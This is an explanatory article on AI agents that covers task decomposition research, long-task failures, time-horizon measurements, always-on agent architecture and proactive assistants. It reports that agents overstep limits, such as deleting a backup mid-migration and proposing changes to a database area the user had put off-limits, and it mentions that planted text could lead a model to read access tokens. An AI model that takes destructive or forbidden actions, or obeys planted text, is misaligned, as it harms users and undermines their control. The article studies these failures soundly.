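The study's statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations held out from the fitting (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A much simpler version using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full model was better at ranking the arrangements and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. It could help a builder choose an arrangement for a familiar type of task, but it poorly predicts how often an agent will succeed at an unfamiliar one.

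The study may also understate what subagents can do on long tasks. Each trial used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, so a single agent's context had little chance to become overloaded. In the model that Anchan and Sen (2026) present in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, dividing a task is worthwhile once the errors avoided by keeping contexts short outweigh the errors added when agents hand over compressed information. Using measurements of both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task, they estimate that the crossover occurs at a depth of 10 and predict that dividing the task is better at depths of 20, 50 and 100.

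More agents aren't always better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested groups of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in groups of around eight, but total tokens kept rising as the group grew. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it doesn't establish eight as the best team size.

### How long tasks fail

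The errors in MAKER's puzzle were wrong moves. Longer and messier tasks fail in other ways, some of which begin before any agent starts a subtask.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, collected more than 3,100 agent runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer either by inserting extra steps or by combining several tasks into one. Success usually held up at first, then dropped sharply. If every step had the same independent chance of failing, the largest drops would have come at the start. The pattern suggests that individual steps become harder as the task gets longer. Where performance collapsed varied a lot between types of work.

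They sorted the failures into seven categories. Three are especially relevant to dividing a task:

- **Wrong subtasks or the wrong order.** In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. The migration then failed, and there was nothing to restore.
- **Lost constraints.** A user told an agent never to touch the payments part of a database. Much later, during a cleanup, the agent proposed deleting an index there. The instruction was still in its context.
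- **Errors carried forward.** An agent built an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis used that table, so all the totals were too high.

Checking each subtask might not catch these problems. The command to delete the backup may run without error, and every calculation based on the faulty table may be correct. The harness has to compare the subtasks with the whole job, including any conditions that must hold throughout.

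Travel planning shows how hard it can be to meet all of a task's constraints at once. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, only 0.6% of GPT-4's itineraries on TravelPlanner were fully acceptable, even though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and combining them with external formal verifiers and critics raised it to about 65% in the best reported setup. A verifier can check the whole trip against the budget, which an agent working on one subtask cannot do.

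An agent that can do each subtask may still fail at the whole task, and adding computation or more agents doesn't reliably help. One study in the synthesis tested ten leading agents and found that neither longer reasoning nor more attempts consistently improved results. The agents often couldn't tell which of several attempts had succeeded. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that, across six multi-agent setups, simply adding agents did not remove the limitations of a single agent, and agents could still lose track of the overall goal.

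Wang and colleagues conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their evidence is thin, because they plotted success against task length for only two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The study can show how those models failed, but not whether the same failures persist as models improve.

### What better models change

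METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this improvement with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, which may be very different from how long the agent runs.

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Four months earlier, Albayaydh and colleagues had cited METR's 2025 finding that models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. That finding is now badly out of date,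 and so is any general claim that agents can't do day-long tasks.

A 50% chance of success is far from dependable. If failures occurred at a constant rate, as in the 99% calculation, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to a little under 9 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%. Actual failures may not follow that curve, and METR estimates an 80% horizon separately. But the example shows why an agent that can complete impressive projects may still need supervision on a much shorter job where mistakes are serious.

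Long tasks are also difficult to measure. In its January update, METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and the results were sensitive to which tasks it included. A program or a person can check the answers to the November tasks that produced the 27-hour figure, but much office work has no such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models tried to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

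The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its general index of capability, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Better models probably make explicit decomposition unnecessary for some tasks. A model that can keep a ten-step job in order doesn't need a harness to give it the steps one by one, and the results on PlanCraft suggest that doing so can make performance worse. In a small example of the same process, Anthropic removed context resets when a newer model no longer needed them. If the 45% threshold is even roughly right, a group of agents will also have little to add on more tasks as single agents improve.

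METR's time horizons can't show where dividing a task into subtasks stops working, because METR tests a model together with a harness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, argues that no single component determines success on long tasks. For example, a harness can summarize earlier work so that a model with a short context window can continue a long task.

Recent harnesses still divide long tasks, but only partly to make each step easier. *OneDayAgent* (2026) breaks everyday requests into an ordered list of subtasks and passes the accumulated results to later subtasks, without the full log of how the agent got them. It also keeps the original request in view so that every subtask serves it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines one subtask at a time, with its own constraints and acceptance criteria, and has a separate process audit the result before moving on.

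These designs use subtasks as places to save progress and catch mistakes. A stronger model may need fewer of them, but a ten-hour run still benefits from points where someone can inspect the work or restart without losing all of it. Subtasks also help when parts of a task can run in parallel, since even a very capable agent finishes sooner if other agents read some of the company filings. Fixed lists of tiny steps, which builders write to compensate for weak models, are the kind of decomposition most likely to disappear. A fair test would compare one current model with and without explicit subtasks as the task gets longer, holding its budget constant.

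### Decomposition needs a goal to start from

All these methods start with a goal that someone supplies. The planner divides it into subtasks, and the votes, checks and audits compare the results with what those subtasks require. They can therefore detect when an agent has done a job badly, but not when it should have been doing a different job.

In the bakery example, the contract requires 60 days' notice. If the bakery feared a price rise and wanted to leave when the fixed price ended on 31 March, it would have to give notice by 30 January. The consultant might care about that date more than anything else in the briefing, but no subtask was to look for signs that the bakery might leave.

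A good agent might mention the date anyway. That would go beyond dividing up the request, because the agent would have judged that keeping the client matters to the consultant and that this is a good time to bring up the date. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, the agent would be proactive.

Goals can also change during a run. Suppose the bakery's owners sell the company on Wednesday and the new owners cancel the meeting. The agent could still complete every subtask correctly and deliver a briefing for a meeting that won't happen. Keeping the original request in view, as *OneDayAgent* does, helps prevent the agent from drifting from its goal, but it can also keep the agent working toward a goal the user has dropped. A builder can add a subtask that checks whether the meeting is still on, but this only works for changes the builder thought of beforehand.

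Giving the agent a much broader goal, such as "look after my clients", would arguably make noticing the January date part of its job. But nobody can write a complete list of subtasks for such a goal, because what needs doing depends on what happens. If the agent divided the goal by client, one subtask might be "look after the bakery", and it would still have to decide what, if anything, the bakery needs today.

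## What lets an agent start work without being asked?

To decide what the bakery needs today, an agent has to run without waiting for a message. Even an always-on agent is idle between runs, so the builder has to design the software that starts it, gives it the right records and delivers its work. Most coding agents need very little of this software. According to The Typical Set's *your agent framework is a chatbot*, they have one source of events (the user's keyboard), one agent, and one session that disappears when the user exits. The design becomes harder when there is more than one event source, agent or session.

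### One event from arrival to delivery

Anthropic names five parts that surround the loop in an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Suppose that late on Monday the bakery's finance director moves Thursday's meeting to Wednesday. In an agent with these parts, the change might travel like this:

1. The calendar service sends a notice to a web address that belongs to the agent. A small program there, the handler, writes the notice into a database table (the event inbox) and marks it as waiting. No model has run yet.
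2. Another program, the worker, finds the waiting event, marks it as in progress and starts a run.
3. The harness loads the agent's notes on the bakery, adds the event and runs the ordinary loop. The model searches the calendar, finds that the new time clashes with a dentist's appointment, and changes the date on the briefing.
4. The model drafts a reply asking the bakery for a later slot. The agent has no permission to write to clients, so the harness holds the draft.
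5. The harness saves the new date in memory and puts a message in the outbox, telling the consultant about the clash and asking for approval of the reply.
6. A sender delivers the message, the worker marks the event as done, and the agent goes back to sleep.

A Panaversity course on building such agents treats an approval as another event. The agent suspends its work and the person's answer wakes it, so no program has to keep running while the consultant decides. If the consultant approves at nine in the evening, the approval can enter the inbox just as the calendar notice did.

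### What breaks when a part is missing

Without an inbox, every source of events would call the agent directly. Anthropic warns that two events arriving together could then start competing runs, and that a crash could lose an event. If the finance director moves Thursday's meeting to Wednesday and emails an explanation in the same minute, two runs start and both read a note with the old date. One updates the note, while the other drafts a reply confirming Thursday. With an inbox, a worker can take the events one at a time, so the second run reads the notes the first one updated. If several workers share the inbox, the builder also needs a lock that limits each client to one run at a time.

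Many services resend a notice that isn't acknowledged quickly, so one calendar change may arrive twice. The inbox can use the notice's identifier to detect and drop the repeat. A crash in the middle of a run is harder to handle. If the worker sends the reply to the bakery and crashes before marking the event as done, the next worker will find the event unfinished and send a second reply. Marking the event as done first would risk sending no reply at all, since the worker could crash between the two steps. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each action, so that the receiving service can ignore repeats. The worker can then retry safely with services that accept such keys.

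Timers have to sit outside the model because the model has no clock. PHP Boy Scout's *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026) describes an agent with a ninety-minute limit that reported using about fifty minutes when only four had passed. A timer should also be a stored record rather than a countdown inside a running program. Cloudflare's developer guide to long-running agents explains that stored schedules on its platform survive a restart, but in-memory timers don't.

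A timer can also fail without producing an error. On 31 August 2026 the company Orbyt Labs used up its budget for GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically. Bartak (2026), in *The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm*, argues from this incident that a system should detect work that never starts, not just report on runs that finish. One way is to have a separate program check that the agent has sent a signal by a set hour. That program must not depend on the same budget.

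The other three parts matter more for an always-on agent than for a prompted one, because nobody is at the keyboard. An agent without memory would start Tuesday's run still expecting a Thursday meeting. An agent without stored permissions would have nobody to ask at 2 a.m., so the builder would have to forbid everything or allow everything. If each run had to deliver its own messages, the consultant could lose a finished briefing because a mail server was down for ten minutes. With an outbox, the sender can retry without calling the model and hold non-urgent messages until morning.

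### Keeping the record outside the process

A run may last for hours, and the computer it runs on can fail at any point. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's first design for hosted agents handled this badly. It put three things in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server:

- the harness;
- the sandbox, where the agent runs code and edits files;
- the session, which is the log of everything that has happened.

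When a container failed, its session was lost. When one stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had gone offline. To find out, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held users' data.

The new design keeps the session log in its own durable storage. The harness adds to the log throughout the run with `emitEvent`. If the harness crashes, `wake(sessionId)` starts a new one, `getSession(id)` fetches the log, and the new harness resumes from the last event. If only the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can retry in a new sandbox.

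A new harness can resume a crashed run from the log because the model keeps nothing between calls. If the bakery run crashes after four of its six tool calls, the new harness can rebuild the context from the log and prompt the model for the fifth. The model receives the same text it would have received without the crash. But if the log contains a request to send an email and no result, the log doesn't show whether the email went out, so safe recovery still depends on giving each action a unique key.

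The separation also made agents quicker to start. Under the old design, every session waited for a container, even if it never used one. Anthropic reports that once containers started only on demand, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. That should help an agent that often starts up, reads two or three records and stops.

Credentials also moved out of the sandbox. Before, code written by the model ran next to the agent's access tokens, so an attacker only had to plant text that got the model to read them. Now the sandbox can't reach the tokens. For many tools, a vault holds them and a separate program uses them on the agent's behalf. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic released both features for its hosted agents in the same June 2026 update. Vaults are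 useful for scheduled runs because nobody is there to type a password when one starts.

### Four ways to wake an agent

Apart from a message, four kinds of trigger can start a run. The table applies each to the consultant's assistant.

| Trigger | Example | Delay in noticing a change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | Write a briefing at 7 a.m. each day | Up to a day | Runs whether or not anyone needs it |
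| Outside event | The calendar service reports a moved meeting | Usually seconds | Misses anything that produces no event |
| Regular self-check | Every half hour, read the notes and decide whether to act | Up to half an hour | Most checks find nothing |
| Model's own judgment | After the briefing, set a check for 20 January | Depends on the date chosen | The model may choose badly or forget |

Outside events are the fastest trigger, but they can't cover everything a client assistant should notice. A client who has stopped replying generates no event, and neither does an approaching deadline.

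A self-check lets an agent start work without being asked. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by Peter Steinberger, this is called a heartbeat. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes how users run OpenClaw on their own computer or a cheap rented server and connect it to their messages, calendar, email and files. Campbell's *How I Added an Agentic Heartbeat to Claude Code Using Built-in Tools* reduces the heartbeat to a timer, a state file and a decision step. The timer wakes the agent, and the model reads the state file, which describes the current situation, then decides whether to act.

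Suppose the consultant's state file records that a reply to the bakery has been awaiting approval since Monday at 17:05. At 17:30 the model reads this and does nothing. At nine the next morning it reads the same line along with the new time, which the harness has added to its input, and sends a reminder. No outside event occurred overnight, so an agent that relied on such events to start would not have run.

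An agent with a half-hourly heartbeat checks for changes 48 times a day and notices them 15 minutes late on average. Halving the delay doubles the number of checks. The cost of these checks is a large part of the case for and against proactive agents.

A model's judgment can't start an idle agent directly, so it has to act through one of the other triggers. A small model can decide which incoming events warrant a full run, or the agent can end one run by setting a timer for another. For instance, after preparing the bakery briefing, the agent could schedule a check for 20 January, ten days before the bakery's deadline for giving notice.

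To schedule a follow-up, the model has to make the tool call that sets the timer. Writing "I'll check again in January" has no effect. *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a first-hand account of running an agent on a one-minute loop, describes this failure. The agent kept planning its next task without adding it to the calendar, and its human collaborator eventually emailed a complaint, which the account quotes. A harness could catch some of these cases by refusing to end a run if the model has mentioned a follow-up but hasn't scheduled one.

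### How dots, Muse and Spark combine the triggers

OpenAI's dots can start work in several ways. Each dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser. Its owner can link it to over 4,000 apps and message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that a dot can also run scheduled checks between conversations. Inside OpenAI, a bug report in Slack is enough to start a dot investigating. According to Reynar, when its owner isn't using it, a dot reads through the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". This resembles a heartbeat without a checklist, since the model must judge both what is worth looking into and whether to mention it.

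Proactive research uses read-only tools, so a wrong guess at this stage can waste the owner's time but can't cancel a subscription or email a client. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes further controls on actions: owners can set Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and it looks up the shop's price-match policy. The dot takes both steps unasked because they only involve reading. Requesting a refund would change something outside ChatGPT, so the dot does that only after the owner approves.

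Users would soon tire of being asked before every action, so ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps offer workspace administrators three levels: "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions". The default is "Important actions", which, according to the June 2026 release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu*, lets ChatGPT read from apps automatically but makes it ask before a step that could have a meaningful outside effect, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. These settings only govern access that ChatGPT already has and don't connect accounts or override the app's own limits, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

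Owners can pause a dot at any time, and since December 2026 an activity view has let them watch, stop or redirect its background work. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes being sceptical of agents until useful notifications began arriving with no input beyond the initial setup. This is one reporter's experience, but it suggests that the background research can find things without a list of instructions.

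What a dot can notice depends on whose apps it reads. Reynar, whose company sells a competing product, imagines a software supplier emailing an office manager that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may well flag the email, but a colleague who planned to cut the number of licences before the renewal may never hear of the change, because that colleague's dot reads a different mailbox.

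Meta's Muse similarly gives users a Feed to start from and nudges them about particular things. Siegler (2026) tested both Muse and dots in *Profoundly Proactive*, and describes agents of this kind as monitoring a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, then working out what to raise. Siegler thinks this will make them succeed, because people who can ask an assistant for anything often don't know what to ask for, and stop using it after one try. Google's Gemini Spark is also of this kind, and MK lists it among agents that read email, run errands and shop.

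### Is an agent woken by a timer proactive?

Builders disagree about what lets an agent start work without being asked. *How to Build and Schedule Local AI Assistants for Daily Tasks* (Shah, 2026) calls most agents reactive because they wait for someone to ask, and presents scheduled assistants as the alternative. HatchWorks, a consultancy, similarly argues that with scheduled and event-driven runs, people no longer have to invoke agents. Both emphasize that nobody has to ask on the day.

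The opposite view is that a user who schedules a task has asked for it in advance. ChatGPT already had scheduled tasks when OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares personalised research each day. VentureBeat called those tasks manual and described Pulse as an attempt at something more automated. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, said that "most agents still need to be told what to do". The definition by Tang and colleagues also fits this view because it excludes preset timers.

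Both answers give odd results in simple cases if they are taken literally. If starting without a message is enough, a nightly backup program is proactive. But if an agent started by a clock can't be proactive, the label depends on details that users can't see. An agent can learn about new email because the mail service sends a notice, or because a timer makes it check the mailbox every minute. It could behave almost identically either way, yet only the first version could count as proactive. The January check on the bakery is also hard to classify, since a clock starts it but the agent chose the date in an earlier run.

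A better test takes two conditions from Tang and colleagues' definition and asks whether the agent, once awake, can stay silent and whether it can raise something nobody listed:

| System | Starts without a message | Woken by a clock | Can decide to stay silent | Can raise something nobody listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly backup | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Daily digest on fixed topics | Yes | Yes | No | No |
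| Alert for overdue invoices | Yes | Yes | Only by a fixed rule | No |
| Review of every code change | Yes | No | No | No |
| Heartbeat with an open goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column doesn't separate these systems. The second groups the heartbeat with the backup program and leaves the code review by itself, although the review and the backup both follow fixed rules. The last two columns identify the agent that uses judgment. Silence alone doesn't show judgment, because the invoice alert is silent on most days and a single line of ordinary code could produce the same result.

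By this test, the answer to the timer dispute can vary even within one product. If an OpenClaw user fills the state file with specific checks, the heartbeat is close to an invoice alert, but if the user writes "look after my clients" instead, the same model on the same timer has to decide what matters.

Shah is right that a digest sent at eight o'clock is useful to someone who would have forgotten to ask for it, whatever anyone calls it. It is also easier to check, because the owner knows something has failed if it doesn't arrive. When an agent that is allowed to stay silent sends nothing, the owner can't tell whether it had nothing to report or missed something.

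## What does a proactive agent watch, and what does watching cost?

A proactive agent can miss something because the information never reached it. Developers can give it more sources to watch, but each one uses computation and power and exposes more of someone's life. Many recent systems therefore run a lightweight program all the time and call a large model only when help seems worthwhile.

### What each source shows

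The table lists the main sources, using the consultant's agent on the day before the bakery meeting.

| Source | What it might show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and calendars | The finance director has asked twice about prices | Phone calls, and any work that involves no message |
| File and application events | The consultant has opened the contract three times this morning | What the consultant was looking for in it |
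| Screen contents | The consultant is scrolling between two clauses on notice periods | Paper, other devices, and whether the consultant is stuck or just reading carefully |
| Location and motion | The consultant is walking past the bakery's head office | Why the consultant is there |
| Microphone | The consultant tells a colleague that the bakery may leave | Anything that nobody mentions aloud |
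| Camera on glasses | The consultant is looking at a rival bakery's price list | Whether a glance means interest, and anything blurred or hidden |

Watching messages and calendars takes little computing because other services already store them as text and can report each change. Logs of file and application events also take little because they are small. Screenshots show much more, but a model has to process a whole image where a log would have one line. Phones and glasses let the agent observe the user away from a desk.

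Seeing more doesn't reliably help an agent predict what a person wants. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well systems predict what a phone user is about to do, using phone-use records from the FingerTip-20K collection. GPT-4.1 was right 7.2% of the time without screenshots, and 13.8% with three screenshots and the user's full history. The best system, which Liu and colleagues built and trained on such records, reached 26.5% with two screenshots and did no better with three. These scores are low for systems that can see the screen, though predicting someone's exact intention is harder than noticing that they might welcome help.

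### The price of asking a large model every time

The simplest way to watch continuously is to ask a language model every few seconds whether to help. Liu and colleagues cite a released desktop demo that does this every 15 seconds by default. That is 240 model calls an hour, or 1,920 in an eight-hour day, and each one processes the recent activity history. If the user needed help ten times that day, more than 99% of the calls would lead to no offer of help, and the user or the provider would still pay for them.

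With a half-hourly heartbeat, the agent would need only 16 calls in the same day, but the consultant might have found the clause or given up by the time the agent detected a problem.

A layered design puts a watcher that uses little compute in front of the large model. The watcher can be a set of rules, a small classifier or a small language model. It scores every event, and the harness calls the large model only when the score passes a threshold. The watcher also has to be fairly accurate, because the large model never receives the events that score below the threshold and so can't correct the watcher's misses.

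### A small network that reads activity as a graph

Suppose the consultant opens `contract.docx` three times in a morning. A text log mentions the file in three separate places, and a language model has to connect them. Liu and colleagues store these connections directly, in a graph:

1. Fixed rules read each event and pick out its "entities", such as files, applications, web pages and search queries. They also add categories, such as the file's type.
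2. The software links each event to its entities and to the events before and after it. The three openings of the contract all link to one file.
3. A small neural network gives each event and entity a list of numbers, based on its text and type and, for events, the time since the previous event.
4. The network updates these numbers three times, using those of each item's neighbours. Information from the first opening can therefore reach the third through the file they share.
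5. The network scores whether the current event calls for help and how relevant each of its entities is.

Leaving out some standard details, the update in step 4 is

$$h_v \leftarrow h_v + g\Big(\sum_{u} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the list of numbers for item $v$, the sum runs over its neighbours $u$, $W$ is a learned matrix and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights $\alpha_{vu}$ depend partly on the type of link, so the network can treat a file differently from a preceding event. The two scores in step 5 are

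$$p_{\text{wake}} = \sigma\big(f_1(h_{\text{event}})\big), \qquad s_{\text{entity}} = \sigma\big(f_2(h_{\text{entity}})\big)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are small learned functions and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p_{\text{wake}}$ is at least 0.5, the harness calls the language model with the last five events, the current one and up to 20 entities ranked by score. The language model then writes the suggestion.

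Both scores are trained on the same examples. An event counts as a reason to wake if the training data contains a proposed task at that point, and an entity counts as relevant if the proposed task mentions it.

The network takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. At 240 checks an hour, it would use about 3 seconds of the laptop's time. A small language model that writes out a suggestion at each check would use about 48 minutes. Much of that difference comes from writing the suggestions, since a similar model that answers only yes or no would need about 39 seconds.

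Liu and colleagues tested suggestion quality on ProactiveBench, which draws on collected and simulated user activity. They used the same network with 14 language models and measured F1, which combines the share of suggestions that were right (precision) with the share of needed suggestions that the agent made (recall). F1 rose for every model, by 16.7 points on average. Their other comparisons help to locate the gain:

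| Setup | Mean F1 over 14 models |
| --- | --- |
| The benchmark's original prompt | 57.3 |
| The language model decides when to speak, with the new rules on style | 61.3 |
| The network decides when to wake it, but the entities are random | 65.4 |
| The language model runs at every event, with the network's entities | 70.7 |
| The network decides when to wake it and which entities to pass on | 74.0 |

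Only about 3 points come from choosing when to wake the language model. Choosing which entities to pass to it seems to matter more, although random entities may mislead a model, which would exaggerate the benefit of good ones. Qwen3-8B started with 15% of its suggestions right and gained 46 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 3.1. Choosing when to wake Qwen3-8B explains little of its gain, since it scored only 3.3 points lower when it ran at every event with the network's entities. Even with the network, the benchmark's automatic judge rejected 32% to 49% of suggestions, depending on the model.

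These results strongly support using a small watcher to reduce cost, but they are weaker evidence that it has good judgment. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, the network scored the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for the best small language model the researchers trained for the job.

It is also unclear how many large-model calls the network would save in ordinary use. In the training data, 88% of events came with a proposed task, a much higher share than in a normal working day. When Liu and colleagues used the network to filter two models already trained to be proactive, it removed only 21% and 25% of their calls. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticize existing datasets for using activity written by language models and isolated tasks that leave out what the user was doing beforehand. A watcher trained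 on such data may learn little about long stretches when the user doesn't need help.

### Turning on the camera when it might matter

On mobile devices, capturing data can use as many resources as interpreting it. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant for smart glasses and a phone that uses low-power sensors to decide how often to use the camera. It tracks location and motion all the time but normally takes a picture only once a minute. If the wearer starts moving or comes near a place such as a shop or station, it takes one every five seconds.

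A model that can read images then examines each picture along with the other sensor data. If it judges that the wearer needs help, the camera stays at the faster rate. Otherwise, the camera can slow down again. After a cue such as walking speeds up the camera, the harness ignores that cue for 20 seconds so it doesn't immediately undo the model's decision.

For the main test, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so a picture every minute can catch many of them, but the half-hourly heartbeat would miss most. ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than the comparison systems', and it produced up to 20.5% fewer false detections.

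Removing the cues that take few resources to collect lowered F1 by only 3.1%, while removing the model's control over the camera lowered it by 21.2%. Motion sensors register walking both when the wearer is browsing in a shop and when they are crossing an empty street, but a price comparison is likely to be useful only in the shop.

ProAgent raised hourly battery use by 4.2% on the phone and 12.1% on one pair of glasses, compared with idling. The prototype relied on external power packs for long sessions.

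Some of the agent's mistakes came from not knowing the user's preferences, rather than from how often it looked. It offered price comparisons on everyday goods to someone who wanted them only for expensive items, and bus times at stops the wearer rarely used. A camera can't show these preferences, so the agent has to learn them from the user.

### Learning from what the user does next

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that learns when to offer help mostly from the user's ordinary behaviour. Its Observer Agent is a language model that runs on the user's own hardware. It reads recent screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, describes what the user is doing, and decides whether to offer help. If it decides to offer help, a separate Execution Agent prepares the suggestion.

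Coco learns from several kinds of behaviour:

- Opening a suggestion counts in favour of the decision to offer it.
- Dismissing or ignoring a suggestion counts against it.
- Asking Coco for help while it is silent counts as a missed opportunity.
- Signs of trouble in the activity record, such as repeating an operation or turning to another AI tool, can also reveal an earlier missed opportunity.

Without evidence of missed opportunities, Coco could learn to avoid rejection by hardly ever speaking. Coco uses the corrected decisions to either rewrite a short list of rules in its prompt or adjust a small set of added weights in the model.

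To test this without recording real users, Shao and colleagues built OSWorld-Persona from 108 recorded computer sessions. A language model labelled when each of four imagined users would want help, and people reviewed the cases labelled "yes". Average F1 for three watcher models rose from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48.

The best of these results, 0.48, is only slightly above the score of about 0.44 that the label counts imply for an agent offering help at every opportunity. That baseline is high because one of the imagined users wants help 81% of the time. Coco was far more selective than such an agent, but its false-alarm rate still rose from 5% to 25%. Nearly all the improvement came from the two users who wanted the most help, and F1 didn't improve for the user who preferred to learn by doing.

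Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco for a week on their own computers. An approximate F1, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Without a comparison group, we can't separate Coco's learning from changes in how people used it. The study also missed times when someone wanted help but didn't ask. The rules Coco learned from one of the researchers suggest that some of the learning was real. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO and stayed silent when the researcher was only reading the document.

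This kind of watching takes much longer than using a graph. Each check took 2.8 seconds on average on a high-end graphics card, and 7.5 seconds with a larger model on a small desktop AI computer. Shao and colleagues did not measure energy use.

### A role is harder to act on than an objective

A proactive agent also needs to know what to look for. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by showing ten systems the same 200 videos under two sets of instructions. One gave a specific question, such as "What is happening with the white car?" The other gave only a broad role, such as a driving assistant that watches the traffic and offers timely information, without mentioning the white car.

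The best system used a small model to decide when to speak and a larger one to decide what to say. It is also called ProAgent but is unrelated to the glasses of that name. Its F1 was 42.4% with the question and 33.5% with the role. Eight of the other nine systems also did worse with the role, and the remaining one barely changed.

Most systems apparently spoke less and missed more of the moments that mattered. If the scoring were the main cause of the gap, the systems should have made more remarks that matched no reference answer, but nine of the ten made fewer. The scoring may still explain part of the gap, because the reference answers were written for the questions. A driving assistant that warned about a cyclist would get no credit if the question concerned the white car.

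Training the small timing model also helped less when the instructions were broad. With the larger model unchanged, it raised F1 by 11.9 points for the questions but only 4.7 for the roles. This is a problem for proactive agents, because an instruction such as "look after my clients" is a role. A consultant who adds "tell me if a client seems likely to leave" would give the watcher something closer to an objective, but would have to think of it beforehand.

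### What continuous capture collects

Even a plain activity log contains file names, web addresses, search queries and the times when the user switched applications. Together these can reveal an illness or a job search that the user has told nobody about. Screenshots add the contents of messages, including those other people wrote. Glasses can record the faces and conversations of strangers. In their glasses study, Yang and colleagues suggest using lights or sounds to tell bystanders when sensing is active, but bystanders could still refuse only by leaving.

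If the watcher runs on the user's own device, the raw stream doesn't have to go to a company's servers. Liu and colleagues' network is small enough to run there, using about 220 megabytes of memory. In Coco's user study, the screenshots and the watcher's records stayed on participants' machines, and the researchers collected only ratings, dismissals and requests for help.

Some information still leaves the device when the agent acts:

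- Coco's Execution Agent uses larger models in the cloud, which may receive parts of its record of the user.
- Liu and colleagues' design passes recent events and file names to a language model, which may run on another company's servers.
- The glasses can use a nearby laptop instead of the cloud for their models, but the prototype looks up nearby places through Google's services, which need the wearer's location. A price lookup also tells an outside service what the wearer is looking at.

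Running the watcher on the user's device reduces how much data leaves it, but the data that does leave is what the watcher selected as most informative about what the user is doing. As a result, a one-line summary of someone's plans may be more sensitive than an hour of screenshots.

The records that stay on the computer are also a risk, since anyone who controls it, including an employer, may be able to read them. Coco prompts its model to leave unnecessary sensitive details out of its memory, but the model may not follow that instruction. Liu and colleagues recommend filters for sensitive information, limits on how long the system keeps data, and separate records for each person who shares a device. Shao and colleagues want consent that is explicit, informed and revocable, and several people in their study asked to see more of what Coco had learned about them. The consultant could give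 that consent, but not for the finance director, whose emails appear in the same screenshots.

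## How can an agent decide whether to step in or stay silent?

Suppose the consultant's agent has worked out that the bakery must give notice by 30 January if it wants to leave when its fixed price ends. The agent has to decide whether to tell the consultant without knowing if the consultant would be glad to hear this, already knows it, or is busy with another client's report. Most methods for making this decision build on a 1999 rule that compares the expected benefit of intervening with the expected disruption.

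### Weighing benefit against interruption

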